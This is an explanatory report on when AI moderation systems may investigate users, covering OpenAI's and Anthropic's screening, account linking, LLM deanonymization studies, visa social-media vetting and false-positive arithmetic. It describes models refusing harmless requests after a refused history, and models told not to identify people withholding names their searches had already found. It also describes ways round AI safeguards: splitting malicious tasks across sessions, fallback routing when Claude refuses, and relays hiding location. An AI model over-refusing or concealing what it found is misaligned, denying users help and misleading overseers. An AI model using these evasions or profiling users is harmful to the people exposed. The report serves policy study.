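# When may an AI moderator investigate the people it screens?

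## What does it mean for an AI moderator to investigate a user?

Companies that offer AI models to the public also enforce rules on how people use them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both forbid planning violence, developing weapons and running scams, among other uses. Software scans what users type, blocks some of it and passes some of it to human reviewers, who can close an account and, in a few cases, have the company call the police. Here, "AI moderator" means this whole system, including the human reviewers.

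A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin, which makes it difficult for a moderator to decide whether to help. In request-only screening, the moderator bases this decision only on the current request. Investigative screening means searching for further information about the user to infer what they intend.

*Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), a research proposal for a social network whose members are AI agents, includes both screening and investigation. In the first stage, a language model reads one post and a description of the community, then decides whether to publish the post. In the second, a model reads the poster's history in date order and looks for hidden agendas. It groups posts that seem to share a purpose, and for each group it labels the user benign or malicious and picks from a list of five intents that range from informing to deceiving.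 This second stage assesses what the poster is trying to do rather than whether a post is acceptable. This is only a proposal, and it applies to AI agents, but AI companies already read people's histories for a similar purpose.

### Five levels of search

An investigation can stop at any of five levels of search, from narrowest to widest: the request, the conversation, the account's history, linked accounts and external traces.

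At level 1 the moderator reads only the request. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an extra automated check that some questions to ChatGPT about biology or cybersecurity set off. The answer then arrives late or not at all. A notice that the check is running does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

At Level 2, the moderator also reads the conversation around the request. A question about when an office building empties is more worrying after an hour of complaints about a former boss than after a chat about cleaning contracts. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update meant to help ChatGPT notice danger that builds up in this way.

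Level 3 is the account's history. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one method, hierarchical summarization, in which software condenses each interaction into a summary, then analyses the summaries together. An operation that floods social media with propaganda may consist of requests that each look like ordinary copywriting, so it can be recognized only when the requests are considered together.

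Level 4 adds linked accounts, which a company believes belong to one person or group based on signals such as payment, device or network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the most notable abuse the company had found, includes an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies (servers that hide where a connection comes from) that a banned "account farm" had also used. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so Anthropic learned much more from the link about the reseller than about the customer who wanted the grant.

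Level 5 covers external traces, meaning anything about the user outside the service, such as web pages, social media posts or an employer's site. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example. A group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Cambodia, had been promoting at least six law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims. OpenAI's investigators looked up the firms. They found no sign of state bar licences, and they found street addresses that do not appear to exist.

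Up to level 3, the moderator looks only at what the user did on the service. At level 4, it relies on a guess that two accounts have the same owner. At level 5, it adds material that the user never gave the company and that someone else may have written. The moderator learns more at each level but also intrudes more, and the legal test of proportionality is meant to weigh that trade-off.

### OpenAI's review process

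OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes how a case of possible violence is handled, from the first alert to police involvement. The process starts with software, which includes classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material.

When one of these tools flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer assesses the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". Human review therefore starts at level 2 and may reach level 3 immediately. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the person meant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer review.

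If the violation merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Both steps require some search at level 4. The user can appeal.

In a smaller number of cases, reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, and OpenAI opens a deeper investigation and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company refers the user to the police. It had not done so when it banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. The referral criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may never type out the target, means and date.

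OpenAI does not disclose how many flags its reviewers dismiss or how many bans it reverses on appeal. It sets no public limit on how far back a reviewer may read, and it names no threshold that a case must pass before anyone looks for a user's other accounts. It says the deeper investigation draws on "additional context" but does not identify the source, and it does not mention web searches. A company has some reason to keep its triggers secret, since people would write around them, but that does not justify withholding error rates.

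### Users of other companies' apps

Many people use OpenAI's models through an app built by another firm. The firm buys access through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and the requests alone don't show OpenAI which customer sent them. Safety identifiers let OpenAI link requests from the same customer. The app maker attaches a string of characters to each request, and the string stays the same for each customer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises making the string by hashing a username or email address (scrambling it with a one-way formula), so that OpenAI receives no name. It also advises app makers to have users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further.

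OpenAI recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them. App makers have a strong incentive to use them, because an identifier lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole app. The mildest response listed in OpenAI's instructions to developers is to delay an answer while extra checks run on it. When OpenAI has high confidence that a violation occurred, it blocks the identifier completely. It currently does this only for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to undo. App makers must do the level 4 work of keeping blocked users from opening new accounts.

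The penalty for suspicious hacking activity is milder. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the user may temporarily lose access after human review and warnings. Users who want access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support. If the app maker has supplied no identifiers, its whole firm may lose access instead. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Its technical reference for developers also describes a "safety case", a record in which OpenAI links an identifier to a warning or deactivation, with space for a reason. Vercel, a cloud firm that passes requests on to several AI providers, says in its documentation, *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, that Anthropic and Meta also receive identifiers.

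In effect, the moderator gets a level 3 history for a person who has no account with it and whose name it does not know. But anyone who already has the person's email address and knows the formula can compute the same string and link it to that address. A company could do this, but OpenAI's guidance on identifiers does not describe such matching, and OpenAI is not known to do it.

### Anthropic's monitoring

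Anthropic's 2025 description of its own monitoring lists tools more than it sets out a procedure. Classifiers, which are versions of Claude, monitor conversations as they happen. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can give Claude extra instructions to steer its reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. Anthropic also looks for patterns of violations and can warn the user or, if the violations are severe, close the account.

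Anthropic's threat intelligence staff study the worst abuse. They compare unusual signs, such as a spike in an account's activity, with normal use, and check the company's own data against outside material such as industry reports. They also monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. This is partly level 5, but watching a hacker forum for new methods of abuse differs from looking up a particular customer. Anthropic does not describe routine searches on the people who use Claude.

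Anthropic's September 2026 report gives an example of an individual investigation. A classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application named a military research institute as the site of the work. Anthropic investigated further because of the content and the affiliation together. The classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the request, so Anthropic was trying to learn who was asking and why, not deciding whether to help.

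Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that safe access to dual-use biology, meaning work that can serve medicine or weapons, will need "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". This is a recommendation for how screening should work, not evidence that Anthropic now checks the institution of every biologist who uses Claude.

### Do the companies search the web about their users?

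OpenAI has searched for users' activity outside ChatGPT, at least in investigations of scams and covert influence campaigns. The best-documented search concerns a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later the same month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish it. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, next to memes attacking Takaichi. Other prompts led them to search Bluesky manually, where they found five accounts that appeared to impersonate a Chinese dissident.

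OpenAI's investigators mostly checked whether an operation the user had described existed, and looked for its output. They did not search a private person's life for clues to character. The case shows that the company has the skill and staff for level 5 and uses them on some users, but it is poor evidence of what happens to the rest.

For everyone else, the privacy policies come closest to an answer. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists payment information, internet addresses and device identifiers among the data the company collects, all of which can be used to link accounts. It also mentions information from "trusted security and safety partners", for preventing fraud and abuse, and public information from the internet, for developing models. The European version has the same wording on both points. Neither passage says that OpenAI searches the web for information about users, but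 they don't rule it out, because the partners are only an example of outside sources and their own information could come from the web.

Anthropic's public statements are also inconclusive. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* tells users of Anthropic's consumer plans that from July 2026 the company may ask them to confirm their age or identity, which means asking users directly rather than searching for information without their knowledge. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, reproduces an Anthropic supplier list that names Sift for fraud and abuse detection on nearly all products. The entry doesn't specify what Sift checks.

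Tools for a much wider search exist. Gioino (2026) reported in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that Persona, which checks users' ages for OpenAI, offers 269 kinds of check. They include a search for "adverse media", unfavourable coverage of a person, in 14 categories such as terrorism and espionage. Persona's chief executive replied that these are options and that no client necessarily needs them all, and the report contains no evidence that OpenAI uses more than age verification. Language models have also made it easy to profile people. Anthropic caught an Iran-linked group that had used Claude to build an automated tool for profiling hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora from public sources. A moderator could build the same kind of tool to profile its own customers, though no document described here shows that one has.

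### Two kinds of mistake and three invented users

A false positive is an innocent user whom the moderator flags, refuses, bans or reports, and a false negative is a dangerous user whom it lets through. The expected number of each depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are dangerous. When that share is tiny, even a careful screen can flag more innocent users than dangerous ones, because it checks so many more innocent users.

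The first of three invented users is a virologist who wants help with a grant application. She plans to alter a virus so that it evades the immune system, and hopes to learn how to make a better vaccine. The same results could help someone make a weapon, and the moderator can't tell from her text which she intends. Her earlier questions or her employer's website might make this clear, but the website might show only that her institute has a military name.

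The second user types that he is going to kill his former manager on Friday. The moderator can refuse to help without a search, but it may need one to tell whether he is planning a murder, venting, or writing dialogue for a thriller. What it finds could determine whether the police visit him.

The third is a newcomer who opens an account and asks for help with a cover letter. The request is harmless and the account has no history, but the newcomer paid with a card that a banned user also used, so all of the suspicion comes from level 4. The newcomer may be the banned user under a new name, the banned user's sister, or a colleague with the same company card.

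## What does looking beyond the request reveal, and how reliable is it?

The virologist's request fits a vaccine project and a weapons project equally well, however carefully the moderator reads it. Someone who knows which gene lets a virus evade the immune system can delete that gene to weaken the virus, or transfer it to make another virus more dangerous. The main argument for investigative screening is that if the moderator can't tell the two purposes apart from the request alone, it needs information from elsewhere.

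Anthropic makes a related argument in its September 2026 threat report. People who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be less capable, while skilled groups write requests that look beneficial. A screen that checks only requests will therefore catch mostly careless people.

Some abuse doesn't show in any single request. Anthropic found a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played people looking for a partner. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented people talked with at least 25,000 real ones. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, supplier lists and tender documents. Each request was ordinary, but together they formed a plan to get European goods around export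 controls.

So a search can find things that request-only screening can't. Whether they show what a user intends is harder to answer.

### Anthropic's biology cases

Anthropic's most detailed account describes the search that followed the blocked chikungunya application. The application placed the work at a military institute but suggested that the researchers were civilians. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to language models. Many were virologists, some with ties to military institutions. The researchers worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so the platform sent their traffic through servers in the United States. It also used a service that keeps no record of what users type. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse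 them.

None of this appeared in the application. From the search, Anthropic learned how the researchers were getting in, and could then warn other AI companies and help take down the relay networks. But the search didn't settle whether the altered virus was meant for a vaccine or a weapon. Later documents from the same project described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain, which could be an accurate description or a disguise.

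The other four cases are no clearer:

- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plan included mutations linked to airborne spread, and the researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context.
- A customer of the reseller's relay described earlier had Claude draft a whole application on orthopoxviruses in about an hour. The application proposed deleting a gene to weaken the virus, and Anthropic's classifiers let it through.
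- A researcher built an atlas of venom molecules in order to design painkillers and antidepressants. The atlas also covered molecules that paralyse.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports.

The vague progress reports are probably the most suspicious detail of the four, and Anthropic found them in the user's exchanges with Claude, without needing to search the wider web. Even these reports could be innocent, since laboratories also keep secrets from rivals.

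Anthropic says the people in these cases are working scientists and that it does "not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names because identifying them could expose them to harm. In the venom and toxin cases, it closed the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. A search can establish where a user connects from, and Anthropic could act on that without deciding what the research was for.

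The signs of concealment in these cases are weaker evidence than they look. The bird flu researcher used a rented server in the United States and a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username. Because of Anthropic's regional restrictions, a scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including vaccine research. A weapons scientist might behave the same way, so the behaviour does little to distinguish one from the other.

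Looking for intent can also fail because people may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. Even a perfect search of such a scientist's history, accounts and public life would have found a sincere person with a harmless purpose. The danger came from the employer, which is a reason to consider a user's institution, but doing so puts everyone who works there under suspicion.

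Anthropic has some evidence on how much a user's institution reveals. It swept 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, so a tie to such an institution did not usually mean worrying work. The sweep is a fairer test of affiliation as a signal than the five case studies, which Anthropic chose as its most notable finds. It is still a rough test, because Anthropic doesn't state how many people were behind the 35 efforts or how it sorted the ordinary work from the rest.

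People who repeat such findings can also drop the caveats. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens with "bad actors" and lists research that could have led to biological weapons as one of their activities. It doesn't mention that Anthropic declined to assert any harmful intent. If Anthropic had published the scientists' names, the story's readers would have seen them described as bad actors.

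A case outside biology shows that most of an offender's activity may reveal little. Anthropic found a small freelance team in Russia using Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. Anthropic identified nine accounts associated with the group. Eight contained only ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who opened just one of those would have found nothing suspicious. Starting from the ninth would have given the investigator reason to suspect the other eight, provided the accounts had been linked correctly.

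### The conversation and the account's history

A user's earlier messages are the evidence closest to the request, and they clearly help a moderator detect some kinds of misuse by showing how separate tasks fit together. The weapons developers in Anthropic's report split their work across many sessions so that no session revealed the whole project. An Iranian malware developer did the same. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into smaller tasks over later sessions.

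OpenAI measured a similar advantage for its May 2026 update to ChatGPT, which covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In long single conversations, using earlier messages improved the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. To carry context across conversations, a model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the gain across conversations was 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

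OpenAI ran these tests on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. The results show that ChatGPT misses danger less often, but they don't show how often it sees danger in a harmless conversation. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rates, so if the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI reports that in ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This is mildly reassuring, but wrongly suspected users may be so rare that their bad experiences would hardly change an average.

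OpenAI also had the summaries graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could reflect many small errors or a few serious fabrications, and an error in a summary carries over into later conversations. Errors matter less while the only consequence is a more cautious answer from ChatGPT, but a reviewer deciding whether to ban someone or call the police would need to read the original messages.

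OpenAI has not extended the method to biology or hacking, though it says it may explore this. In hacking, some evidence suggests that models don't use conversation history well. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) placed ambiguous cybersecurity requests after different scripted conversations. Compared with the same request on its own, models complied 17.5 percentage points less often when the history showed earlier requests being refused and almost 6 points more often when it showed them being accepted, a gap of about 23 points.

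The models may have recognized where a series of requests was heading, but the drop in help doesn't establish that they recognized a harmful purpose, because harmless requests also got less help. If a moderator relies on history, a past refusal can make a user's next request look worse. That refusal may have been a false positive, in which case the moderator is treating its own error as evidence about the user. A patient attacker can also start with a few requests that are easily accepted, so that later ones look better.

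Conversations also reveal a lot that is unrelated to danger. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had one model play each person in a chat with a second model acting as a support chatbot. They told the first model to keep personal details private by default. A separate model then read only the conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, including age, occupation and severity of depression.

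Between 33% and 41% of each profile was recoverable. When the model inferred an attribute, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and short conversations were not noticeably safer than long ones. The people were simulated, so real users may disclose more or less, although Wang and colleagues found a similar overall amount of disclosure in real counselling transcripts.

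A moderator usually acts on one guess rather than three, so the relevant figure is 76.5%, which means nearly one guess in four is wrong. None of the 21 attributes is an intention. A moderator reading the chat of the user who threatened his former manager would probably learn about his job and his state of mind. It might then give these too much weight when judging whether he meant the threat.

### Linked accounts

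*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that linking accounts can go wrong. The moderator may split one person's activity across several records, so no single record looks dangerous. Or it may merge strangers into one record, so each looks responsible for what the others did.

Users can easily split their activity across accounts on purpose. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions under new identities. A moderator with access only to the new accounts would have had no record of the operator's earlier activity.

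Merging can happen even within a single account. The relay used for the orthopoxvirus application exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and its customers had no connection to one another. A summary of that account's history would have described these customers as one person.

In a much larger example from Anthropic's report, Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period it passed on almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had good grounds to link those accounts to one operation and close them, but the requests came from customers who thought they were using Kimi. A moderator that went on to judge those customers would have been investigating Moonshot's victims.

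Theft causes the same confusion. Criminals who broke into a series of companies stole one company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The attacks appeared to come from the company whose key was stolen.

These examples also show that different links support different conclusions. A shared payment card, like the newcomer's, is good evidence that two users are connected, but it doesn't show how. A shared internet address is weaker evidence. Anthropic noticed that two Chinese surveillance operations had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic through the same servers. That is a reason to look further, but many unrelated customers might use the same exit. Anthropic grades some of its links in words, such as "high confidence" that one contractor was behind two groups of accounts, but a reader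 can't convert such a grade into an error rate.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models can link profiles based on what people write. They split each Reddit user's posts by date into two profiles. The models then summarized every profile, searched 10,000 candidates for the other half, compared the most likely matches and rated their own confidence. At a setting strict enough that 99% of its matches were correct, the system still linked a third of the users.

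Splitting one person's posts by date makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because people tend to keep writing about the same things. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match users across different film communities on Reddit. At the same strictness, the system found only 2.8% of them. Linking someone's work account to one they use for something shameful or criminal is probably more like the second test.

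The two Reddit tests also assumed that every profile had a matching profile to find, but most real accounts have none. If the system matches one of these accounts anyway, it merges two strangers. Lermen and colleagues estimated what would happen if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. A simpler version of their system could still get 90% of its matches right, but only by proposing so few that it missed about nine in ten of the real pairs. A moderator that links accounts only when it is highly confident will therefore make mostly splitting errors, and lowering that threshold will produce more merging errors.

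Sun and colleagues conclude that without reliable linkage, no screen can both stop determined misuse and spare innocent users. Companies can try to make linkage reliable by asking users to prove who they are, as trusted access schemes do, instead of inferring links from cards and servers.

### Working out who a user is

A moderator has to know who someone is before it can search the web for them. The company often has a name from a payment card or an email address, but when people reach its models through a reseller or another firm's app, it may have only what they typed. Recent experiments show that a language model can often find a name from that text alone, though it sometimes names the wrong person.

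Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. The model identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

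Those users were probably easier to find than most, since they had already published their identities. Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some details. Out of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the model appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly. The researchers judged these matches by hand because nobody had confirmed the scientists' identities.

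*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided that problem by generating 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The interviews included facts about each person's work but not their name. The five best set-ups, each a model with particular settings and web search, named 47% to 48% of the people.

Names were much more likely to be right when the model stated high confidence in them. The six strongest set-ups were right on only 18% to 45% of all the names they gave, but on 89% to 97% of those they marked as high or very high confidence. That accuracy is high enough to be useful, but the 3% to 11% of confident answers that were wrong could still harm people. The labels also mean different things in different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "very high" names were right 97% of the time, but its "high" names were right only 44% of the time.

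The model's wrong answers were often real people. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model still got the answer wrong, it named a specific wrong individual 82% of the time. A moderator that made such a mistake could attribute a stranger's criminal record or political posts to the virologist, or her question about viruses to the stranger.

Another experiment by Wen and Li suggests why such an error might be hard to correct. They replaced true details in some of the interviews with plausible false ones, which cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%. Several of the reasoning models found that the new details contradicted their leading candidate, but treated the contradictions as transcript mistakes and kept the candidate. They were right in this case because the details were false, but an investigator that explains away contradictory evidence will also do so when its candidate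 is wrong.

All these figures come from people who are unusually visible online. Wen and Li also went through all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews, which included creative professionals and other workers as well as scientists. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived repeated checks. The rate for an average user is probably closer to 3.4% than to 47%, although the lower figure counts only matches the researchers could verify.

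It is also hard to keep a model from identifying people. Three of the models that Wen and Li tested could name 15% to 28% of the interviewees from their training alone, without searching the web. So even if a company forbids its moderator to search the web, the moderator might still recognize some users from their conversations. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, the models gave far fewer names. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, its searches had already found it.

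A model may even identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models anonymous records alongside records that contained names, and set them a harmless analysis task. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. So a moderator asked only whether a user seems to be a real biologist could also identify that user by name.

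Ko and colleagues also used search histories that AOL, an internet company, had released without names in 2006. They picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. A model with web access proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated ten of them from public evidence. Because they had chosen promising histories, this result doesn't show how often the method would work on the general public. But a moderator that identifies a user to check one suspicion also links that person to every other search in the history, including any about illness, debt or a family crisis.

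### Do external traces show who is dangerous?

Once the moderator has found the right person, it has to decide whether posts, profiles and web pages reveal a threat. The longest public record of this kind of screening comes from the US government, which has spent a decade checking the social media of people who want to enter the country.

The checks grew out of the terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Two weeks later, 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to look for terrorist connections in applicants' social media, according to the department's Office of Inspector General. The department ran a series of pilot programmes, which the inspector general reviewed. It planned to expand the checks even though, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported, he found that it had not tracked whether officers linked accounts to the right applicants or whether the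 posts they found were grounds for refusing entry.

Matching accounts to people was a problem from the start. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting* pointed out that a terrorist can give officials a false or incomplete list of accounts, while honest applicants list real ones that take officials time to read. The checks may therefore give officials the most material on the people who pose the least threat. The same could easily happen to an AI moderator. A virologist with a staff page, a publication list and an active social media account gives it much more to misread than someone who has prepared a clean identity.

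The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that opposes the checks, has collected the government's own assessments, including a 2016 briefing on four pilots that covered refugees. In three of them, the social media accounts showed no clear link to a security concern, even for applicants whom other checks had marked as potential threats. In the fourth, officials found nothing derogatory about anyone. The department reported that it was hard to tell whether posts were authentic or true, and what they meant in their social context. Another 2016 review found that other government records could give a fuller picture of an applicant than social media did.

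The 2016 briefing is the most informative of these documents because it compared social media with other evidence about the same people. Either the other checks were right and social media missed real threats, or they were wrong and the applicants were harmless. The briefing doesn't show which, but neither possibility supports the idea that posts reveal dangers that other records miss.

Later reviews were also critical. In 2017 the department's privacy office found that officials had relied on a few anecdotes to show that the checks on visa-free travellers worked. In 2021 the White House budget office rejected a plan to collect more social media names, partly because the department had not shown that they were of practical use. That year the National Counterterrorism Center also found that social media names had "very little impact on improving the screening accuracy of relevant systems".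 The finding appears in emails that the Knight First Amendment Institute obtained through a lawsuit and described in *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles*. An official worried that the wording would make the programme look bad, and the group discussed rewriting it.

Both institutes campaign against the checks, so they have reason to choose the most damaging documents. But the documents are the government's own, and a government that wanted to defend the programme had good reason to release more favourable ones. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that federal agencies have provided almost no information about whether the monitoring works. The checks have kept growing anyway. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that the State Department was extending them to more types of visa.

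Visa officers look through the posts of millions of people who have done nothing to attract attention, whereas an AI moderator may start from a specific alarming request. The government's experience is therefore strong evidence against searching the web for everyone who opens an account, but weaker evidence against looking up one person who has asked for help with a dangerous virus. Officials in the 2016 briefing made a similar distinction, objecting that mass screening took staff away from more targeted work.

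This record also doesn't answer the question raised by the man who threatened his former manager. The visa reviews looked for links to terrorism and other security concerns, and OpenAI's tests used conversations written for the purpose. Neither followed real people to see which of them later attacked someone. A moderator who finds angry posts or photographs of guns on this man's social media therefore can't learn from either source how often such findings precede violence.

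Information from outside the request is more reliable when the moderator uses it to check a specific claim. OpenAI could check whether the supposed law firms described earlier were real by looking for licences and street addresses, which a real firm would have. A moderator could also check whether the virologist's institute exists and lists her among its staff. A match would make it less likely that she had invented her job, though an impostor could use a real scientist's name. It would not show what she or her employer meant to do with the virus.

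## How often would each kind of screening be wrong, and at what cost?

A moderator can judge 99.5% of innocent users correctly and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags. This happens when dangerous users are rare, and Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the effect. Let b be the base rate, s the share of dangerous users that a check catches, and f the share of innocent users that it wrongly flags. Of all users, a fraction bs are dangerous and flagged, and a fraction (1 − b)f are innocent and flagged. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged users who are in fact dangerous, is therefore:

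bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

### An illustrative example

Nobody knows what share of an AI service's users are dangerous, so these figures are invented. Suppose that 10 of a service's 1,000,000 users are dangerous, and that a request screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The screen would flag 9 dangerous users and about 5,000 innocent ones. Its predictive value, the share of flagged users who are dangerous, would be 0.18%.

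The moderator then investigates only the people it has flagged. It correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous users among them and wrongly confirms its suspicion of 5% of the innocent ones. About 8 dangerous users and 250 innocent ones remain under suspicion, so the predictive value rises to 3.1%.

| Procedure | People searched | Dangerous users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Predictive value |
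|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request screen only | 0 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% |
| Request screen, then investigate those it flags | 5,009 | 8 | 250 | 3.1% |
| Investigate everyone, with no request screen | 1,000,000 | 9 | 50,000 | 0.018% |
| Investigate everyone, flag those who fail both checks | 1,000,000 | 8 | 250 | 3.1% |

The last row has the same result as the second, with about 200 times as many searches.

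In this example, investigating the flagged users mainly protects innocent people from the request screen's mistakes. It clears about 4,750 of them, which is a large benefit if the moderator would otherwise have refused them all. It doesn't catch any new dangerous users, because the moderator never investigates the one the request screen missed. The investigation also wrongly clears roughly one dangerous user whom the screen had flagged.

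To catch people whose requests look harmless, the moderator has to investigate users it has no reason to suspect. If it investigates everyone and flags anyone who fails either check, it catches 9.9 of the 10 dangerous users on average, but it also flags almost 55,000 innocent people. Compared with the request screen alone, it catches less than one more dangerous user on average and flags about 50,000 more innocent people. That additional dangerous user may matter more than the other nine, since Anthropic found that skilled groups write requests that look beneficial, but the moderator would still have to pick that person out of about 55,000 flagged users.

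Flags are more often correct when dangerous users are more common. If there were 1,000 dangerous users among the million, the request screen and the investigation together would flag 810 of them and 250 innocent users, so 76% of the people flagged would be dangerous. The same procedure could therefore work well against spammers, who are common, but be wrong nearly every time it flags someone as a bioweapons developer, because they are rare.

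### Why two checks are worth less than they seem

The 3.1% figure depends on the assumption, probably false, that innocent people who make alarming requests are no more likely than other innocent people to look alarming when investigated. The virologist asks about viruses because she works on them, and her earlier questions, her publications and her employer's website are about viruses for the same reason. An investigator who treats each of these as a new reason for suspicion is counting the same fact, her job, several times.

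A similar problem arises when one AI model checks another's verdict. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). If a Claude model also conducted the investigation, it could misread a request in the same way as the classifier that flagged it.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the paper's measure, the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

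The multiplier can only illustrate the problem, because picking the better answer is a different task from judging a user. If shared mistakes made the investigation 7.7 times as likely to confirm the request screen's suspicion of innocent people, it would do so for 38.5% of those flagged instead of 5%. About 1,900 innocent people would remain under suspicion instead of 250, and the share of people under suspicion who were dangerous would fall from 3.1% to 0.4%. Shared evidence could also help the investigation recognize dangerous users, but in this example it could identify at most one more.

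*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues disagree in part, since the leading models they tested shared errors about as much across companies as within the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, a different kind of AI judge, made many of the same errors, so passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

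Hossain and colleagues did find that one combination, leading models with small, freely downloadable ones, shared few errors. Adding five of the small models to six leading ones doubled the amount of independent evidence but improved accuracy only slightly, because the small models were wrong much more often. A moderator would probably learn more from a new fact than from another model's opinion, provided the fact comes from a different source than the request. For example, the virologist's institute could confirm that it runs the project she describes.

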